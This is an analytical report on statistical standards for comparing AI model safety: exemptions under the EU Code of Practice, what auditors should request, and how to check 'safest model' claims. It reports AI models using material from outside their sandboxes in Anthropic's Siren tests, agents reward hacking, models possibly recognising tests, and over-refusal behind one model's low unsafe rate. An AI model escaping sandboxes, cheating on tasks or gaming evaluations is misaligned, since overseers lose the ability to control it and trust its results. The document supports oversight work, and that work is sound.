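A lower score counts as safer because the condition is mainly about dangerous abilities. For example, a model that solves fewer hacking problems gives attackers less help. The statistics are otherwise the same as for unsafe-action rates. When judging the benchmark scores and the known differences, the developer must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

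A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Usual duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Does not apply for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Does not apply for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Does not apply if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
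| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Does not apply |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office and justify its claim that the model meets the criteria for the exemption. But the exemption makes a wrong claim harder to notice, because outside evaluators lose their guaranteed access, the public may never see a summary, and the AI Office has to judge the case largely from the developer's account.

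The exemption could also let a series of minor increases in risk add up to a large one. Appendix 2 of the Code does not expressly stop a model that qualified as similarly safe from serving as the next reference, provided it has completed the rest of the assessment. Outside evaluators might then test no model after the first. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting only independently tested models as references.

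### Whether a smaller evaluation is easier to pass

Suppose the reference model solves 40% of the problems on a hacking benchmark, and the new model would solve 50% if the benchmark were long enough. A regulator could define "similar" in at least three ways:

- The test finds no statistically significant increase.
- The new model's measured score is at most 1 point higher.
- The 95% interval for the difference ends below a fixed margin of 5 points.

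The next table shows how often the new model would pass under each definition if the problems are independent. The last column shows how often a model as capable as the reference would pass with the fixed margin.

| Problems per model | No significant increase | At most 1 point higher | Fixed margin | Fixed margin, equally capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 18% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 200 | 48% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
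| 500 | 11% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 36% |
| 1,500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 80% |

If regulators counted failure to find a difference as similarity, the developer of the more dangerous model could pass 83% of the time by testing on 50 problems. With 1,500 problems, it would almost certainly fail. Comparing the measured scores is better but still rewards small tests, especially if the developer can repeat them. With five separate sets of 50 problems, the more dangerous model would pass at least once 63% of the time. With the fixed margin, a small test is hard for any model to pass, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to run a large test.

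The Code's wording does not support the first definition. A test on 50 problems has a margin of error of almost 20 points, which is not negligible. The required safety margin is also evidence against that definition, because greater measurement error calls for a wider margin, which makes it harder for the model to pass. Samwald and colleagues also specify that readers should interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a reading that rewards weak tests would defeat that purpose.

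The text does not give a number for "negligible", "minor" or "sufficiently wide", and it sets no confidence level, statistical power or minimum number of problems. A developer could take "within a negligible margin of error" to mean that its measured score may be slightly higher, which is close to the second definition. It could then argue that its small test was precise enough and that any increase was minor. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how closely the AI Office examines the justification.

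The requirement that all scores be no higher also gives developers a reason to choose fewer benchmarks. On five independent benchmarks of 1,500 problems each, a model exactly as capable as the reference would come within 1 point on all five only 18% of the time. The conditions about foreseen scenarios and known differences have a similar weakness, because a developer that looks less hard will know of fewer differences.

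A fixed margin with required power would remove most of the incentive to test less. It could work as follows:

1. The AI Office names the benchmarks for each risk and sets a margin for each one.
2. Before testing, the developer shows that its planned test would pass an equally capable model at least 80% of the time.
3. The developer runs both models under the same conditions and computes the interval for the difference, allowing for problems that are closely related.
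4. The new model qualifies only if the interval ends below the margin on every benchmark. Otherwise the usual duties apply, including external evaluation.

This is a non-inferiority test in which the regulator chooses the margin. The Code already describes a margin in words, by letting developers disregard minor increases, but doesn't give a number. The power requirement mainly stops developers from running many small tests until one passes. A model that exceeds the reference by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

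The strict rule requires a much larger test. An equally capable model would need about 2,600 problems on each of five independent benchmarks to have an 80% chance of passing all five. That may be feasible for multiple-choice questions but not for long tasks in which an agent uses tools. A developer that cannot run such a large test can still release the model after an external evaluation if the risks are otherwise acceptable, so the strict rule is not a ban.

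The AI Office may be able to define a negligible margin of error for each type of benchmark through guidance, without waiting for a new version of the Code. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between.

### Comparisons in developers' own frameworks

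Companies that sign the Code must also write their own safety frameworks. For the main systemic risks, each framework must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A tier acts as an upper limit, so the company can apply it without comparing models. The company must justify its tiers, but the Code does not require it to state a confidence level or any other statistical rule for deciding whether a model has reached one.

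Comparative clauses need more scrutiny. A developer might use one to skip a round of tests because a new model is close to its predecessor, or to relax a safeguard because a rival has released a similar model without it. An auditor should check that such a clause names the reference model, the measure and the largest acceptable difference, and that an inconclusive result leaves the normal requirement in place. A clause that only requires "no meaningful difference" has the same weakness as the first definition in the table.

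Comparing a model with a rival's is the more dangerous kind of comparison, because a company could become less safe whenever a competitor did. The Code largely prevents this for similarly safe models. A developer that did not build the reference model needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, including that model's parameters, and rivals rarely share this information.

Another, looser clause exempts a model from the Code's security duties, which protect against theft and leaks, if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The clause does not define how to measure this. If a new model were exactly as capable as 20 downloadable models, it would still score below at least one of them 20 times in 21 by chance. The developer should therefore have to name one downloadable model in advance and show with a confidence interval that its own model is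 less capable.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who sees only a summary cannot tell whether a result came from careful testing or luck. The table lists what to request for any comparison of two models.

| Request | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The plan, with proof of its date | Whether the margin, tasks or main measure changed after the results came in |
| The result of every trial, with its task, model version, settings and transcript | Whether the published rates and intervals are correct |
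| The number of tasks and the number of trials of each | How much independent evidence there is |
| The clustering method | Whether the analysis treated repeated or closely related tasks as independent |
| Every comparison made, including unpublished ones | Whether the reported result is the best of many |
| Failed, excluded and repeated runs | Whether the missing runs favour one model |
| A rerun on tasks the developer has not seen | Whether the result holds beyond the tasks used to develop the model |

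The auditor should receive the plan before the first trial. A plan handed over with the results proves little, because the developer may have written several and kept the one that worked.

Trial-level data let the auditor recompute everything else. For example, a developer may report 1,000 trials that are really ten trials on each of 100 tasks. If the intraclass correlation is 0.48, as in the ClawsBench pilot, those trials provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones. The same data give the correlation between two models' results, which a paired comparison needs.

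The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is too few to detect uncommon unsafe behavior reliably. If a model acts unsafely in 5% of trials, five samples will contain no unsafe action 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should routinely do so when a developer claims the exemption. The Code also requires developers to report all relevant evaluation results and how they obtained them, but it does not require them to give the AI Office a plan written before testing.

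Transcripts reveal failures that may not show up in a score. Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to check transcripts of agents in a customer service test against rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but the final scores would not have shown this.

Failed runs can change a comparison more than sampling error does. Suppose two models each have 500 trials and 25 recorded unsafe actions, but 50 of the new model's runs crashed. If the crashed runs are excluded, the new model's rate of unsafe actions is 5.6%, compared with 5% for the old model. If every crashed run had involved an unsafe action, the new model's rate would be 15%. The true rate is probably closer to 5.6%, but the auditor needs the logs to check. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor should report both rates.

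For the rerun, the auditor writes new tasks of the same kind and runs both models on them. Suppose the developer found unsafe actions in 50 of 1,000 independent trials, and the auditor finds them in 24 of 200 new tasks. The rate has risen from 5% to 12%, a gap of about 2.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The new tasks may simply be harder, so the auditor also has to test the reference model. If its rate rises by about as much, the comparison may still hold even though the developer's absolute rate was too low.

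Under the Code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep the tasks unseen for the next audit. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a precedent in the United States, a government programme that began in July 2026 and tests models on data they could not have seen in advance. The programme covers models that process images and text, but does not assess the safety of agents.

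The risk of revealing trade secrets is a good reason for developers not to publish all trial-level data, but a weak reason to withhold the data from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The Code already calls for external evaluators to protect commercial information and have proper security.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the main official guidance on testing language models is voluntary and in draft form. NIST announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and comments closed on March 31. The draft covers setting goals and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

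Several of the draft's practices match the audit requests above. According to Princeton University's comment, evaluators should analyse the uncertainty in their results, including variation between trials and the choice of test items, qualify their claims, and consider publishing item-level results as well as averages. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that an analysis may not account for variation in prompt format or test environment. An auditor could therefore cite the draft to support most of those requests, but a developer could refuse them without breaking any rule.

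AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST's early-December list of updates included no final version, although the list is incomplete and also omits the January draft. NIST published the final version of the companion report on statistical models, NIST AI 800-3, earlier in 2026. It has meanwhile turned to other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released on November 24, covers how to measure how much AI improves what people can do, and is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.)

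Guidance written specifically for outside evaluators also leaves a gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends:

- deciding what to measure before running an evaluation;
- using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items;
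- keeping test questions or answers private;
- checking automatic grading against human judgements;
- recording every change to the test procedure and its effect on the results.

But the document is mainly about capabilities. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, including tests that measure unsafe-action rates, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an auditor won't find a rule there for deciding whether two models are similarly safe. It also leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation are good practice, and a developer could exploit that uncertainty to claim similarity from a small test.

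Auditors will soon face these questions in practice. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted in December:

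| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its pledges |

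The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. 凤凰网科技 adds that the "critical areas" the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. None of the five commitments specifies what evidence an auditor must see or how to treat an inconclusive comparison.

The content of each audit depends largely on the company's contract with its auditor. An auditor has the most bargaining power before signing, and should secure access to trial-level data, failed runs and both models then. The contract should also let the auditor choose the tasks for the rerun, because the company pays for the audit and benefits from an easy one. The internal standards due in January could set the margins and state that existing safeguards stay in place after an inconclusive result.

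## Making and checking a "safest model" claim

A company that calls its model the safest is claiming that the model is safer than every rival, often without naming the rivals, the kind of harm or the test conditions. Nobody can check the claim until the company supplies those details.

### What the claim requires

A company can justify the claim if it meets four conditions:

1. The claim names the harmful behaviour and the setting, including the harness and permissions.
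2. It lists the rival models, with their exact versions and the date of the test.
3. The test shows a lower unsafe-action rate than each listed rival, after correction for every comparison the company could have advertised.
4. A second test on new tasks confirms the lead, because the apparent winner of the first test was probably lucky to some extent.

Safety results can depend on the setting even within one benchmark. Across all their experiments, Li and colleagues found that unsafe-action rates were about 10 percentage points higher on ClawsBench tasks involving several office services than on tasks involving only one. A company that had tested its assistant only on email could not advertise it as the safest for office work in general.

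A product name may also cover more than one model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when those safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. A test of Mythos 5.2 would therefore not support a claim about how Fable 5.2 handles hacking requests.

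The list of rivals needs a date because it soon becomes incomplete. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety-test results, lists five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A company that had shown its model to be the safest on the market at the start of that month would have needed to compare it with five more models by the 18th.

The closest rival determines how large the test must be. Under the assumptions used earlier for ClawsBench, and without correcting for multiple comparisons, it takes about 43 tasks to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Claude Opus 4.6, but about 790 to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that cannot run such a large test can still claim that its model is safer than the rivals it clearly beat, as long as the company names them.

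Few developers could meet all four conditions today, but the conditions apply only to the claim that a model is the safest. A developer can still publish every measured rate with its interval, whatever the test result. This addresses the objection some will raise that customers lose useful information.

### Wording the result

The figures in this table are invented.

| Result | Wording the test supports | Wording to avoid |
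|---|---|---|
| Shown difference | "On 500 new office tasks, model A took unsafe actions less often than B, C and D. Its lead over B, the closest, was 6 points (95% interval 2 to 10)." | "A is the safest AI assistant." |
| Tie | "Either A or B may have the lowest unsafe-action rate of the four models. The test ruled out C and D." | "A is the safest", or "A and B are equally safe." |
| Shown non-inferiority | "The new model's unsafe-action rate is less than 2 points above the old model's, the limit we set before testing (difference 0.5 points, 95% interval −0.9 to 1.9)." | "The new model is as safe as the old one." |
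| Inconclusive test | "Both models took unsafe actions in 5% of trials, but the new model's true rate could be about 4 points higher. We had set a limit of 2 points, so the test did not settle the question." | "We found no difference in safety." |

"Lowest measured rate" is accurate if the number is correct, but many readers will take it to mean "safest". The company should therefore state next to the claim, not in a footnote, that the test did not distinguish between the leading models.

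A buyer can explain a purchase by writing, "We chose A because it had the lowest measured rate and the lowest price. The test did not show that A is safer than B."

### "Safest (7%)" in the ClawsBench caption

Li and colleagues write in the caption to their main chart that "GPT-5.4 is safest (7%)". Elsewhere in the paper, they report that no pairwise difference was significant after correction and that GPT-5.4's low rate partly reflects its refusals to work. Someone who copies the chart into a presentation will copy the caption without those qualifications.

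The caption could mean only that GPT-5.4 was safest on these 24 tasks. On that reading, its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is clear, as calculated earlier, but its 3-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is only about 1.2 standard errors. The test therefore does not establish even this narrower claim.

The same caption describes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the only model that trails on ordinary tasks, although that gap also failed the correction.

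The chart is otherwise better than most. It has error bars, which the caption identifies as 95% intervals that allow for repeated trials of the same task. A more accurate caption would be only slightly longer: "GPT-5.4 had the lowest measured rate (7%), but no difference between models was significant after correction."

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox test

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic has tested how often its models use material from outside the sandbox. The test covered more than 1,800 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), and Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1% of them. The last column of the table below assumes 1,800 independent scenarios per model.

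| Compared with Mythos 5.2 | Rate | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 points | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 3.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36 points | 29 |

Mythos 5.2 used outside material in about 56 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in about 59. The test does not show which model is safer. Detecting a gap this small with 80% probability would require about 121,000 independent scenarios per model.

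The data might instead support a claim that the two models are nearly the same. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.3 points, so Anthropic could claim equivalence within 2 points if it had set that margin before testing. Both this claim and the claimed lead over Sonnet 5.5 depend on how closely related the scenarios are. The data would support neither if the scenarios together provided less information than about 750 independent ones.

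The gap from Mythos 5 is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. It would still be about 3.5 standard errors if the whole test provided only as much information as 26 independent scenarios. Some of the gap could come from the newer model recognising tests more often, a problem that cheema raises about Anthropic's results.

Two news headlines about Mythos 5.2 omitted the baseline for a real improvement, which was Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) is titled *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, and Pogorelec's headline includes the phrase "less sandbox-breaking behavior". A customer choosing between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily read either one as a reason to prefer Mythos. Adding "than Mythos 5" would prevent that.

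The choice of measure can change the impression even more. Anthropic published a separate test called Siren two weeks after releasing Mythos 5.2. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives agents routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and places something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. But Faisal reports that the newest four used what they found without reasonable justification from the task in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

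For the same models on the same test, a critic could truthfully quote the figure of a third and a salesperson the figure of under 2%. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) avoids this confusion by explaining that the lower figures measure unauthorised use, not attempts to get out.

Siren also shows why a "safest model" claim has to include the setting in which the models were tested. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, then tried adding three safeguards: clear rules about the sandbox, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action. With all three, the rate of unjustified use was 0% for five of the six models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The differences between models nearly disappeared, so a company that sets up its agents carefully may gain little safety on this measure by switching models.

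A measured rate of 0% still needs an upper limit on the true rate. Siren's more than 1,700 scenarios are variations on 26 sandbox environments. Counting each environment once gives a limit of 11%, compared with about 0.2% if all the scenarios were independent.

### What public rankings show

*Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan publishes every result but keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. The front page shows each model's rates without uncertainty intervals, so readers cannot tell from that page which models are tied.

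One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. If Sol's cheating rate were 7.5 percentage points higher than Astra's in just one scenario and the same in the other 24, that would account for the entire gap.

The next table gives rough standard errors for a claim about agents' work in general. It assumes many runs of each scenario and independent results for the models.

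| Compared with GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Rate | Gap in standard errors if each scenario always gives the same result | Gap in standard errors if the intraclass correlation is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Astra and Sol are effectively tied. A buyer who had planned to compare Astra with Hydrogen before seeing the results could reasonably conclude that Astra cheats less. A buyer who picked that pair after seeing the results needs stronger evidence, because the benchmark's 20 models make 190 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons would require a difference of about 3.7 standard errors. The scenario-level results could give a firmer answer about Astra and Hydrogen, and might settle the comparison between Astra and Neon.

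Some gaps between models are clearly large enough in Gray Swan's public competitions, where people try to make models break their rules. In the November 2026 contest, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate of successful attempts, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%. Even with only 200 independent attempts per model, that gap would be nearly five standard errors and would remain significant after correction for all 276 pairs of the 24 models. This establishes a difference between the top and bottom of the table, but showing that Terra is the hardest model to break also requires showing that it beats the runner-up, which the front page does not list.

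Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It covers 56 models and combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The introductory text doesn't mention margins of error or ties, so readers should check the leaderboard for both before treating neighbouring models as different.

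A composite score also depends on its weights. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than helpful answers. In this invented example, a simple weighted average combines the two:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with 70% weight on refusals | Score with 90% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 99% | 80% | 93.3 | 97.1 |
| Model Y | 95% | 96% | 95.3 | 95.1 |

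Model Y complies with five times as many harmful requests as the other model, yet it ranks first if refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the composite score. The order reverses once that weight passes 80%. A more precise test would not settle which model should rank first, because that depends on how much harm is done by answering a harmful request compared with refusing a harmless one. Anyone quoting a composite score should also report the separate rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal.

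The index is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves malicious tool calls for a future version, so the top-ranked model could still delete a customer's files. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without safety filters. The results fairly reflect what a determined attacker could get from each, but they are less useful to a company that would run an open model behind its own filter.

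### Charts and tables that exaggerate a lead

Many error bars show only one standard error in each direction, though readers often take them to show almost the full range of plausible values. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, and recommends roughly doubling its length before comparing models. If two bars of equal length just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when they show one standard error and 0.006 when they show 95% intervals.

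On ClawsBench, the published 95% intervals for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 overlap, and a rough p-value for the pair is 0.08 even before correction. The shorter bars would run from about 3% to 11% for GPT-5.4 and from 15% to 31% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap between them would give the false impression that the benchmark distinguishes the two models.

Some charts have error bars with no clear definition. Arawjo found that Scale AI labels its error bars only as a "range", and that Anthropic describes some recent ones as coming from bootstrap sampling within problems but gives no confidence level. Sampling within problems leaves out the error from the choice of tasks, so these bars can be far too short for a buyer's purpose. Arawjo credits the research organisation METR with clearly labelled 95% intervals, although they are so faint that readers may miss them.

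Arawjo also suggests replacing hard-edged bars with ones that are solid across the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% interval. In experiments by other researchers, people judged uncertainty more accurately from fading bars. For a "safest" claim, plotting each rival's difference from the leader, with an interval for that difference, would help even more, since readers otherwise have to work it out from two separate bars.

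Bolding the best number in a table doesn't show how uncertain that number is. In the main ClawsBench table, Li and colleagues bold GPT-5.4's 7% and Opus's safe completion rate of 50%. Three other models had safe completion rates of 48%, so Opus's lead amounts to two or three trials out of 120, and the intervals are more than 30 points wide. It is fairer to bold every model in the tied set, or none.

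A seller can also choose the measure on which its model does best. Using only ClawsBench results, OpenAI could advertise that its model had the lowest unsafe-action rate. Anthropic could advertise that Opus had the highest safe completion rate, or that Sonnet 4.6 never broke the rule about client contracts on OpenClaw. Each claim would be accurate, but none would show that the model is the safest.

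Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical tests. When a paper reports neither a test nor a confidence interval, readers can still compare the size of the gap between the models' scores with the number of tasks.

### A checklist for a "safest" claim

A journalist or buyer can often answer the first four questions from published material. The others may require asking the company, which an auditor is in the best position to do. If the company does not answer, a journalist can still report the measured rates but should not repeat the "safest" claim as fact.

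1. What harm did the test measure, in what setting, with which model versions and on what date?
2. Which rival came closest, and does the interval for the difference from that rival exclude zero after correction?
3. How many unsafe trials separate the two models? With equal numbers of independent trials and low rates, the counts must differ by more than about twice the square root of their sum. Counts of 56 and 59 would have to differ by about 21.
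4. How many different tasks were there? If the trials repeat a few tasks, the gap has to be larger than question 3 suggests.
5. Do the error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval, and do they allow for the choice of tasks?
6. Did the safest-looking model do as much useful work as its rivals?
7. Which other models, measures and settings did the company test, and what were those results?
8. Has anyone repeated the comparison on tasks that the developer had not seen?
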